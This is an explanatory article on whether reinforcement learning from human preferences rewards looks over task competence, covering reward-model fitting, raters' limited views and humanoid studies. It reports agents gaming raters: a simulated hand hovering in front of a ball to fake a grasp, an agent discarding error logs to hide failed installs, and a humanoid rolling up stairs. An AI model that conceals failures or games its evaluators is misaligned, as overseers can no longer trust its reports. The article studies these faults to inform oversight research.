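# Does human preference feedback reward appearance over task competence in reinforcement learning?

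## How comparisons between behaviours become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an agent (such as a simulated robot, a game-playing program or a language model) on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Developers use it for goals that a person can recognise on sight but cannot easily write as a formula. However, the people comparing the behaviours, called raters, may favour behaviour that looks smooth or human over behaviour that does the job. An agent trained on their choices could then learn to look better without improving at the task.

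A rater might watch two clips, each a couple of seconds long, of a simulated two-legged robot whose task is to walk to a flag. In the left clip, the robot lurches, drags one foot and reaches the flag. In the right clip, it strides upright, swinging its arms as a person would, but misses the flag by a metre. A rater with the task firmly in mind will pick the left clip, but one who has a poor view of the flag or simply likes the stride might not. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents trained purely for reward often behave like the robot in the left clip, accomplishing their tasks while shaking, spinning and otherwise moving as no person would.

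### Policy, reward and return

At each step an agent receives an observation of its surroundings, such as its joint angles or the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. The policy is the rule that leads from observation to action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's numerical parameters. The agent also receives a reward at each step, a single number for how good or bad things are at that moment. The return adds these numbers up over a stretch of behaviour:

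$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count a little less; with $\gamma = 1$, the return is a plain sum of the rewards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, describes the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return. The learning algorithm searches for this policy by trial and error, making actions that led to a high return more likely and other actions less likely.

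An engineer usually writes the reward. For the walking robot, it could be 1 on reaching the flag and 0 at every other moment. The lurching robot then earns a return of 1 and the striding robot earns 0, regardless of gait. This rule is simple but hard to learn from, because a robot that starts by moving at random will almost never reach the flag. So the engineer adds points for staying upright or moving forward, each a guess about what will help the robot get there. For tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes the general view that a hand-written reward can rarely capture everything its designer wants.

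### The training loop

The egg and the table are examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the present form of the method. Christiano and colleagues replaced the engineer's formula with a reward model, a second neural network that takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. Training then runs in a loop.

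1. The agent acts. The reward model scores each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total. At the outset the policy is random, so the first clips show a robot twitching on the floor. In the robotics tasks a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage.
2. A program cuts the behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and chooses pairs to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random resamplings of the same judgements, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. They called this a crude stand-in for asking the most informative question.
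3. A rater compares the two clips and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with the stored comparisons.
5. The policy trains on the revised reward, produces new behaviour, and the program sends new clips to the rater.

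These processes run at the same time, so the agent keeps training while the rater judges its behaviour. Feedback has to continue throughout training because, as the policy changes, the agent gets into situations that no rater has judged, where the reward model can only extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, warn that if feedback stops early, the model can score such situations too highly and the agent will learn odd behaviour to reach them.

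Contractors did most of the judging in that work. For each task, they read a one- or two-sentence description and a short guide to good and bad behaviour, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer. The guide's instructions were to select the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they had seen in it. For a one-legged hopping robot, they were to favour movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. The raters compared clips instead of scoring them out of ten because Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare far more consistently than they score.

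Human raters judge less than 1% of what the agent does. The reward model scores the rest in their place, so it matters how the model turns their choices into numbers.

### From a choice to a number

The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things on the evidence of paired comparisons. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over clip A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over clip B. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

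$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If the two sums are equal, the chance that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches one as A's sum rises further above the other. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise a loss, a number that is large when the predictions disagree with the raters:

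$$L = -\sum \big( \mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A) \big)$$

The sum is over all stored comparisons. If the rater chose A, then $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$. If the rater chose B, then $\mu_A = 0$ and $\mu_B = 1$. If the rater called a tie, both equal one half.

Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model gives the lurching clip a total of 2 and the striding clip a total of 1. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the lurch is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the rater chooses the lurch, this pair adds $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, to the loss, and the fitting procedure widens the gap between the two totals slightly. If the rater chooses the stride, the pair adds $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31. This larger error leads to a larger correction, which raises the reward for whatever the striding clip contains.

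Raters also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random. The predicted chance in the example then becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05$, or about 0.71. The change matters more when the two totals are far apart. No predicted chance can fall below 5%, so one wrong answer adds at most about 3 to the loss. Without the adjustment, a wrong answer on a pair whose totals differ by 8 would add about 8.

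Only the difference between the two totals enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the fitting as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions against treating the result as an absolute measurement. A reward model fitted this way has no set reward value that means the task is done. If both robots miss the flag, the rater can still prefer one of them, and the preferred failure earns the higher reward.

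The formula also doesn't include the raters' reasons. Suppose raters compare a hundred pairs like the one above and choose the stride, which misses the flag, sixty times. The loss is lowest when the model predicts that choice with probability 0.6, which requires a reward difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, in favour of the stride. The difference is the same whether the sixty raters misjudged the distance, admired the walk or had good grounds for their choice. The policy then trains on that difference, and hard training can make the agent strongly favour behaviour that raters only slightly preferred.

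### The backflip

In the best-known demonstration of the method, Christiano and colleagues trained the one-legged hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The simulator had no reward for this behaviour. One or more of the researchers acted as raters and judged about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. In that time the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, because the simulation ran much faster than real time. It learned to do the flip consistently.

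OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, compared this with the usual approach of writing a reward by hand, which the researchers had spent two hours doing for the backflip. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height and, to a lesser extent, with the effort in its joints and its backward drift. The robot trained on this formula also learned to flip, but the announcement called the result "a lot less elegant".

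This result persuaded people because an hour of comparisons had beaten two hours of skilled work on a goal that anyone can judge but hardly anyone can specify. But it showed only an advantage in looks. Both robots could flip, and the evidence that one was better is a pair of videos, with no score for how high each robot flipped or how reliably it landed. The raters were also the people who had thought up the goal, rather than contractors working from a two-sentence brief. The paper also reports training agents on tasks with a known score, using both human raters and synthetic ones (programs that always choose the clip with the higher score), which is a fairer test of competence. The backflip shows that comparisons can convey a goal with little human effort, but not how much of what they conveyed was "flip" and how much was "flip nicely", though one might reasonably want both.

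### The same loop for language models

The same loop works for a language model with few changes. The model is the policy, the user's prompt is the observation, and the text of the response is the action. The rater compares two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model usually scores the whole response rather than each step, and it is fitted with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Training starts from a model that has already learned to write from a large body of text, so there is no early stage of random actions. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from that starting model, according to the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

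Raters also judge written responses relative to each other. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Lambert notes that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than its rival, and lists length, formatting and flattery among the things known to sway raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Such features can make a written response look better to a rater, as a good stride does for movement.

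Robotics also still uses pairwise comparison, but learned or simulated judges have replaced people in many of the methods described in *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour.

### Three explanations for a gap

Appearance covers the features that make behaviour or output look good without themselves completing the task, such as a natural gait, a confident tone or neat formatting. Human-likeness, the degree to which raters find that behaviour resembles a person's, is a kind of appearance that matters especially for simulated bodies and game characters. Task competence is how well and how efficiently an agent does what it was asked to do. Researchers cannot measure competence directly, so they estimate it with a task score, such as distance covered, goals reached or tests passed, which a program computes without the rater's input.

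Appearance and competence often go together, since a robot that keeps its balance tends to look better and get further. The interesting cases, where raters prefer one agent but another scores higher on the task, can arise in three different ways.

The rater may not have seen the failure. In the flag example, the camera might point along the robot's path, so a miss of one metre looks like a hit, or the clip might end a moment too soon. Casper and colleagues treat this as a problem of partial observability, in which the quality of the behaviour depends on something the clip does not show. They add that a rater with all the information may still overlook the failure if the work is hard to judge, as with a subtle error in a long summary. In both cases the rater wants what the designer wants, and would have chosen differently with a better view or more help.

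Alternatively, the rater may have seen the miss and preferred the stride anyway. Perhaps the instructions were vague, the rater thought a good walk was a better basis for later success than a lucky stumble, or the rater enjoyed watching it. Better cameras would not help in this case, but a different question might, such as whether the walker reached the flag, asked separately from how well it walked.

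The remaining possibility is that the rater was right and the task score was a poor measure of what people wanted. If the score counts only whether a walking robot reaches the flag, a robot that drags its foot and nearly falls can still get a perfect score, though few buyers would consider it perfect. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar point about simulated humanoids. The reward functions for most such tasks leave a lot unspecified, so two policies can both score well but differ widely in how human-like they are, and the more human-like one sometimes scores lower. If this explanation is right, the gap between ratings and scores comes from a flaw in the score, and getting raters to agree with the score would make the agent worse.

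The rater's button press looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes extra evidence about whether the rater believed the task had succeeded, whether a clearer view changes the choice, and whether the score measures what the designer cares about. Even with that evidence, the cases can be hard to distinguish. The standard versions of the 2017 robot tasks subtract points for large torques (forceful twisting at the joints). Torque isn't visible on video, so a rater could easily prefer a smooth-looking clip that gets a lower official score. One could call that an unseen failure, but Christiano and colleagues held that a score with such a penalty does not represent what people want from the clips, and they removed the penalty. That seems fair for a simulated robot, though the owner of a real one might want to keep the penalty because motors wear out.

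## What a rater can and cannot see

A video doesn't show torque, but torque is secondary when the task is to walk. When the task is to grasp an object, the video may not show whether the agent has grasped it.

### The hand in front of the ball

In the same 2017 project, researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. OpenAI reported that the agent instead learned to put the hand between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball.

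The hand could appear to grasp the ball without holding it because a single camera flattens depth. A hand hovering in front of a ball covers part of it in the picture, just as a hand closed around it does. In a real room, a viewer could tell the two apart by shadows, familiar sizes or stepping to one side, but the raters had one fixed view of a sparse simulated scene.

Training settled on the hover because it was the easier way to win comparisons. To grasp the ball, the agent has to bring the fingers around it, close them at the right moment and keep hold. To hover, it only has to get between the camera and the ball, which a policy acting almost at random is far more likely to do by chance. Once raters had chosen enough of these clips for a hover to earn as much as a grasp, learning the harder skill would not have increased the agent's reward. This could happen without the agent having any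 notion of a rater. In the project's other robotics tasks, the reward model used the simulator's own readings of positions and speeds. If that was also true here, it could have learned to distinguish a hover from a grasp, but the raters' choices did not train it to do so.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count this as a wrongly specified reward, with human feedback as the source of the error. They argue that such errors matter more as learning algorithms improve, since a weak algorithm may never find the loophole. They also suggest that additional feedback can correct such exploits. That depends on what the raters can see, because they would probably have favoured the hover again in another thousand comparisons from the same camera.

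Raters had mistaken the agent's hovering for grasping, so OpenAI drew thick white lines in the scene to help them judge depth. OpenAI said in its announcement that this addressed the problem, but it didn't report how many times raters had made the mistake or the agent's success rate afterwards.

### Rewarding what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this kind of failure into a general theory. Their rater does not see the full course of events $s$, only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log file. From it the rater forms a belief $B$, which assigns a probability to each course of events $s'$ that might have taken place. If $G$ is the true return, the behaviour appears to the rater to be worth

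$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

The rater then chooses between two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, using this apparent return instead of the true one. The rater's belief can be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one. Otherwise, the modeled rater has no bias toward a nice-looking gait and never gets tired. Lang and colleagues call their assumption optimistic and expect real raters to do at least as badly.

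With unlimited comparisons, standard training picks the policy with the highest average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when it should pick the one with the highest average true return, $J$. To describe what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues measure how far the rater overestimates a policy's behaviour on average, $\bar{E}^+$, and how far the rater underestimates it, $\bar{E}^-$. They then define two faults in a trained policy $\pi$, relative to the truly best policy $\pi^*$:

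- Deceptive inflation: $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$. The rater overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better for it.
- Overjustification: $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi^*)$. The rater underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse work.

The hovering hand is an example of deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

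In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5 points. The agent can also end the command with a suffix that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses 6 points. Half of all attempts succeed.

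A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suffix. A concealed failure leaves a log that shows the driver and nothing else, exactly as if the agent had stopped there. Suppose that a rater who sees this short log thinks the two explanations equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a concealed failure is worth $1 - 6 = -5$, so the short log looks like $-2$. An openly logged failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. The concealed failure is therefore the worst of these outcomes, but it looks better than an honest failure. Averaging over successes and failures gives these totals:

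| What the agent does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on the rater's choices selects the behaviour in the last row, even if the rater suspects a cover-up. With these numbers, training favours concealment until the rater thinks the chance of a cover-up is above five in six. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

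A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and the rater puts the chance of a cover-up at nine in ten. The best policy is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater values it at $-4.4$. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth $-2.5$, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore produces an agent that tries to install CUDA even though it will probably fail, because the log will show that the agent hid nothing. A robot hand with the same fault might hold the ball up to the camera before putting it in the right place.

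The gap would close if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. A rater who knows that a hand always hovers, for example, won't mistake hovering for grasping. But in practice, raters judge a policy that keeps changing. The examples are toy problems with simulated raters, so they can't show how common these faults are. They do show that missing information is enough to cause the faults, even when raters have no preference for appearance.

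### When more comparisons cannot help

Under standard training, extra comparisons only make the reward model a more exact copy of the apparent return. An obvious improvement is to build the rater's beliefs into the fitting. Lang and colleagues show that this can still fall short, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of what the rater believes. The comparisons then determine the true return only up to a constant and anything in the set

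$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The set $\ker B$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the rater's beliefs, and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains every change that a reward on individual states could produce. A change in both sets alters what the agent should do but leaves all of the rater's comparisons the same.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the suffix, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two rewards. If the rater thinks both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with the suffix and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it changes none of the predicted choices. A reward model with these absurd values fits the data perfectly, but an agent trained on it will use the suffix to discard its errors. Lang and colleagues tried belief-aware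 fitting in four settings and got the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the ambiguity was present there too. In the setting shown in the table, the agent kept concealing errors.

In other cases the ambiguity can be resolved. Another of their agents installs Python and may then install the numerical library NumPy. If NumPy installs without adding anything to the log, the rater can't tell this quiet success from stopping after Python. But because rewards add up over states, one can work out the value of stopping from behaviour that the rater can identify. It equals the value of failing at NumPy after installing Python, minus the value of failing at it without Python, plus the value of doing nothing. One can then infer the value of a quiet success from the rater's response to the ambiguous log. So comparing different situations can help even when repeating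 comparisons of the same ambiguous view would not.

The theory assumes that raters hold probabilities over entire courses of events, which nobody does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these with beliefs about features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. They propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approves of a hovering hand in the belief that it is holding the ball, the approval should count in favour of grasping. They prove that this recovers the rater's values if the rater's beliefs, taken over all the clips, span every combination of features that can occur. In the ball task, this condition would fail if no clip let a rater recognise a hover. The learner could infer that grasping was good but would have no evidence about hovering. The method also needs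 a model of what raters believe, for which Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary plan based on large pretrained models.

Blocking the camera also counts as observation interference, which *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines as any action that leaves a person with a less informative view than another available action would. The paper notes that an assistant must sometimes leave the person with less information to get the work done. A robot arm, for instance, may have to cross the camera's line of sight. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with facts that the learning system can't observe, such as a user's goals. A reward model that scores each observation separately can't distinguish two histories that lead to the same observation, so it may be unable to represent the right reward.

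### What a clip leaves out

Very short clips give raters too little time to work out what is going on. Christiano and colleagues found that people spent a while understanding the situation in short clips, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length. They chose the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional, because longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. They still suspected that short clips had confused raters of the Atari game Q\*bert. *SP3O* (2026) analyses the same trade-off mathematically. When clips are too short, raters misjudge how promising the last moment is, and more footage cannot remove the resulting error. Clips that are too long yield fewer comparisons from the same amount of footage, which makes the estimate noisier. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*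 (2022), simulated raters compared clips of 1 to 20 steps. Longer clips improved learning in several conditions and made no difference in at least one.

The ball is the clearest case of a bad viewpoint, but still images have the same problem. *Same Object, Different Grasps* (2020) asked crowd workers whether a robot's grip on an object suited a given task. It considered three-dimensional grasps highly ambiguous on a flat screen, so it showed each one from three angles. Letting raters choose the camera may not solve this. All twelve participants in a preliminary study in *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) preferred to watch a robot arm from the front. But when *FARPLS* later picked out key moments for raters to inspect, it used a different camera for collisions and an overhead one to show how close a can came to the table's edge.

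The participants in that study compared clips of the arm moving cans into bins, and all of them put safety or efficiency first. But they could not see contact force or power use, which bear directly on both. They said they would take these into account if they had the figures. One participant also missed a minor collision between a can and the table. Raters can see speed, but only roughly. In the human experiments for *S-EPOA* (2024), the researchers themselves judged 1.5-second clips of simulated running robots. According to their instructions for one robot, the exact target speed was unknown, so a rater could pick the faster runner without knowing whether either was fast enough. If the speeds looked similar, the rater was to go by distance.

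A clip can also miss the outcome. Christiano and colleagues told raters of Atari games to treat a clip that began just after the agent's death as average play, so the death itself could go unpunished. Other clips stop before the result. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used clips of three actions and ensured that 72 of 500 pairs included one in which the agent reached an end state. Earlier work had found such clips essential for learning a reward in that task, assuming that raters add up the rewards within each clip.

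Designers can reduce the damage by deciding in advance how raters should treat what they can't see. In the 2017 work's pendulum task, the pendulum often swung off the screen. Raters were to answer "can't tell" in many such cases, but to prefer a visible pendulum that was still up over one out of sight. This rule removes any advantage in letting the pendulum leave the screen. *H2R-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generated videos of robots handling objects, goes further and excludes any source clip in which an obstruction makes the goal or a required contact impossible to judge.

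### Supplying the missing information

Giving raters the information they lacked can help show whether they chose a failed attempt because they could not see the failure or because they liked how it looked. Raters might compare a robot hand that hovers smoothly near an object with one that grasps it clumsily, first from the front and then with a side view that reveals the gap between the hovering hand and the object. Raters who switch to the clumsy grasp wanted success but had not seen that the hover failed. If raters agree that the hovering hand is empty and still choose it, they have some other reason, such as liking how it looks.

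Asking raters whether they saw everything isn't enough. In a larger study by Lyu and colleagues, 21 people compared plain videos, and another 21 also had key moments to replay, charts of unusual measurements and reminders to stay attentive. When asked whether they might have overlooked important details, the two groups gave almost the same rating, near the middle of a seven-point scale. Their confidence didn't differ significantly either. But when a pair of videos came up again, the group with extra help repeated its earlier choice 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the other group.

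The 79% figure means that about one choice in five changed without new information, so the test needs a baseline in which some raters see the same clips twice with nothing added. Extra information may also change what raters care about. A force gauge on the screen, for example, may lead them to weigh force more heavily, so it helps to ask separately whether the task succeeded.

The white lines in the ball task were an informal version of this test. Raters who could judge depth apparently stopped rewarding the hover, which suggests that they had wanted a grasp all along. The study by Lyu and colleagues can't settle the question, because it tested several aids together and measured consistency. Every clip also showed a successful placement, so the extra information could not help raters detect a failure.

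The most systematic evidence comes from AI judges, models that take the place of human raters. *ROVER* (2025) found that these judges tracked a robot's progress better from a camera on its wrist than from fixed cameras to either side, probably because the arm or the object blocked the fixed views. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that hiding the decisive part of the picture made nearly every judge less accurate. All five judges that could take in several camera views separately did better with a reduced main view plus two other views than with a single view that showed enough to decide. None of the judges had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient, and most of those that compared pairs of images still reported progress when the view contained no evidence about the task.

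## Human-likeness against measured performance in simulated bodies

A rater with a perfect view can still favour the agent that does the task less well. Simulated humanoids are useful for studying this because the simulator records exactly how fast a body moved or how close it came to a pose, and nearly everyone has firm opinions about how a body should move. Several research groups have trained humanoid agents in different ways, measured their performance, and shown people videos of them. The viewers mostly favoured the more human-like agent, often by very large margins and sometimes when it had the lower score. The interpretation of these results depends on what the researchers asked the viewers.

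Suppose one robot lurches to a flag it is meant to reach, while another walks smoothly past it. A rater asked which robot looks more human should choose the second, and that choice doesn't show that the rater puts looks ahead of the task. If asked which robot reached the flag, the rater should choose the first. Asking which robot is better leaves the rater to decide how much gait and reaching the flag each matter. The worry is that a good gait makes a failure look like a success, or that people who must pick one agent will give up performance for looks. Only questions about success or overall preference can test that.

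### Which agent looks more human

In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, Hansen and colleagues (2024) asked raters only about appearance. They trained a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints to run along a corridor, jump over hurdles and gaps, get around walls and climb stairs. The reward on all five tasks was proportional to forward speed.

The researchers compared two learning systems. TD-MPC2, a general-purpose algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans ahead, controlled the joints directly. Puppeteer, the researchers' own system, has two agents. The lower one first learns to reproduce 836 clips of recorded human movement. The upper one then learns the task by giving the lower one target positions for the head, hands and feet, so all of Puppeteer's movements come from a controller trained on human movement. The two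 systems earned similar rewards except on the stairs, where TD-MPC2 earned more.

The raters were 46 undergraduate and graduate students. Each watched ten pairs of ten-second clips, two pairs per task, and said which motion looked more "natural" and "human-like", or that the two were equal. The instructions explained this as looking more like the behaviour of a real human. Of the 460 answers, 449 favoured Puppeteer, nine were ties and two favoured TD-MPC2, a share the main text rounds down to 0%.

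Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, a team led from Meta, ran a larger comparison in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their method, FB-CPR, trains one agent for many tasks at once, using about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. For each task, the policy learns to choose actions that maximise

$$F(s, a, z)^\top z + \alpha \, Q(s, a, z)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the body, $a$ is the action and $z$ is a list of numbers that stands for the task. The first term estimates how much reward the action will eventually bring. The second estimates how closely the resulting movement will resemble the recordings, according to a network that learns to tell the two apart. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the resemblance counts. When someone supplies a new reward function, a short calculation finds the matching $z$, and the agent attempts the task without further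 training.

The researchers compared FB-CPR with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trained from scratch on each task using only the score. They trained three TD3 agents per task and used the best. They made a pair of videos for each of 45 reward tasks, such as moving forward or raising one arm, and 50 target poses. Fifty raters saw each pair without knowing which agent was which, and could choose either agent, both or neither as human-like. They chose FB-CPR in 83% of cases on the reward tasks and TD3 in 4%. On the poses, they chose FB-CPR in 69% of cases and TD3 in 6%, and rated the two equally in 20%. In nine further tasks that combined walking with raised arms, about 98% of raters found FB-CPR more natural.

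Such one-sided results are to be expected when only one agent has practised human movement. They show that people can easily recognise the difference, and that an agent trained only on a score can move very strangely without losing points. They can't show whether people would accept worse task performance in return for a more human-like gait.

### Rolling up the stairs

The stairs task in the study by Hansen and colleagues looks like the clearest case of raters preferring the lower-scoring agent. TD-MPC2 got up the stairs faster than Puppeteer, but it rolled while Puppeteer walked. Participants found the walking more natural in 86 of 92 answers. The preference for Puppeteer was even more lopsided on the other four tasks, according to the paper's table of votes, although the paper describes it as especially pronounced on the stairs task.

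This shouldn't count against the raters, because they were asked which agent looked more like a person, and people don't roll up stairs. Hansen and colleagues call the rolling reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. They describe the task as walking up the stairs, but the reward was for forward speed, however the body produced it. They ended each episode as soon as any joint other than a foot touched the floor, because TD-MPC2's behaviour became highly unrealistic without this rule, but the rule evidently didn't prevent rolling.

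If participants had also called the walker the better stair-climber, they would probably have been right, because a real humanoid that rolled up a staircase would likely damage itself and anything it was carrying. Here the task score is a poor measure of what people want, and a higher score is weak evidence of competence.

The same problem is easy to see in a reward that Tirinzoni and colleagues deliberately wrote in the way a layperson might describe running, as moving at high speed:

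$$r = 1 \ \text{ if } \ v_x^2 + v_y^2 > 2, \ \text{ otherwise } \ 0$$

The symbols $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the horizontal speeds of the pelvis. The formula has no terms for legs, posture or direction, so any movement that keeps the pelvis going fast enough gets the maximum reward. A tumble can therefore score as well as a run, though a person watching could tell them apart. FB-CPR ran forward, probably because most of the running in its recordings was forward. TD3 produced what the researchers call completely unnatural behaviour on vague rewards of this kind.

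This reply doesn't cover every case, though. For a goal such as matching a pose, the score measures almost directly what the designer asked for, so it is harder to blame the score if raters misjudge success.

### Whether the agent succeeded

Tirinzoni and colleagues asked raters about success separately for each agent. On reward tasks, raters read a short description of the goal, such as standing with the left hand at hip height and the right hand above the head. On pose tasks, they saw a picture of the target pose. They then said whether the behaviour in each video achieved the objective.

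On the reward tasks, FB-CPR earned an average return of 152 against TD3's 250, or about 61%, but raters judged the two agents successful about equally often. This is possibly because the raters answered yes or no, while the return measures how much or how long. On the jumping task, FB-CPR earned only 38% of TD3's return, yet the paper lists jumping among the behaviours that both agents produced. Whether the raters missed something important depends on whether the designer wanted any jump, even a weak one, or the best possible jump, and the written description may not have specified which.

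The pose tasks are a stricter test. The simulator counts a success if the body reaches the target pose at any point in the episode, and it recorded success rates of 48% for FB-CPR and 98% for TD3. The main text reports that FB-CPR's rate was 6% higher and TD3's 11% lower when people judged success instead. If these are percentage points, raters put FB-CPR at about 54% and TD3 at about 87%, which cuts TD3's lead from 50 points to about 33.

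An appendix to the same paper contradicts this, stating that raters gave FB-CPR the better success rate on the pose tasks. If the appendix is right, it would be strong evidence that preference feedback rewards appearance over competence, since raters would have reversed a very large difference in measured success. The main text seems safer to rely on because it gives the sizes of the changes and explicitly states that TD3 had the higher success rate, but the contradiction weakens this result.

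Even by the main text's account, both figures shifted in favour of the more human-like agent. For FB-CPR, the simulator's strict criterion may explain the change. For example, FB-CPR never met the criterion for a sitting pose with the hands on the legs, but it scored 0.59 out of 1 on proximity, which measures how close the body stays to the target over the whole episode. Some other sitting and lying poses show the same pattern. A person comparing the video with a picture could reasonably accept a near miss that the simulator counts as a failure.

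That explanation doesn't work for TD3. Its average proximity on the poses was at least 0.96, so it wasn't just passing through the target. Raters still marked it down. They may have noticed something the distance measure leaves out, such as shaking, or an ungainly route to the right pose may have made the result look like a failure. Tirinzoni and colleagues noticed in the videos that TD3 tended to reach its goals faster but with lower-quality movement. Showing raters only a still image of the final pose could separate these possibilities. If they then accepted it, the movement beforehand must have put them off.

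However, raters didn't always equate natural movement with success. The appendix reports that they sometimes called FB-CPR human-like on tasks where they also judged that it had failed, but it doesn't report how often. The form let them record these judgments separately. A single question about which agent was better would have forced them to combine the two without recording how they weighed each one.

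### Preferring the slower runner

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, did ask for an overall preference. Eureka uses a language model, GPT-4, to write code for reward functions. A program trains an agent on each candidate function, measures its task score and sends the results to GPT-4, which then writes better candidates. A simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible and was scored on forward speed. The best agent from this automatic search scored 7.53.

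In a second version, a person watched the agent and wrote the feedback. The first agent moved in something like a forward squat jump, so the person asked for running. The next one alternated its legs but waddled like a duck, with its torso very low. After the person asked for upright running, the agent hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then revised the reward and dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, which the person asked it to restore. The agent trained on the resulting reward reached a speed of 5.58, about 26% slower than the agent from the automatic version.

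Twenty students who had not worked on the project then watched a video of each agent, in random order, and fifteen said they preferred the slower one.

Here people do seem to have given up measured performance for something else, on a question that let them weigh everything together, but the evidence is weak. If the students had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 4% of the time. With only twenty votes, the true share of people who prefer the slower agent could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to almost nine in ten. The comparison also used only one pair of videos, so the result may reflect those two runs as much as the agents.

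The reasons for the votes are unclear too. The students may not have noticed the difference in speed, especially if the camera moved with the runner. They may have noticed it but preferred a normal run, or thought that speed alone was a bad measure of running, which is fair when the alternatives include squat-jumping and hopping. Ma and colleagues say that the slower agent had a safer and more stable gait. If so, many engineers would choose it as well. Fall counts for each agent would have helped to settle this, but the comparison includes only speed and votes.

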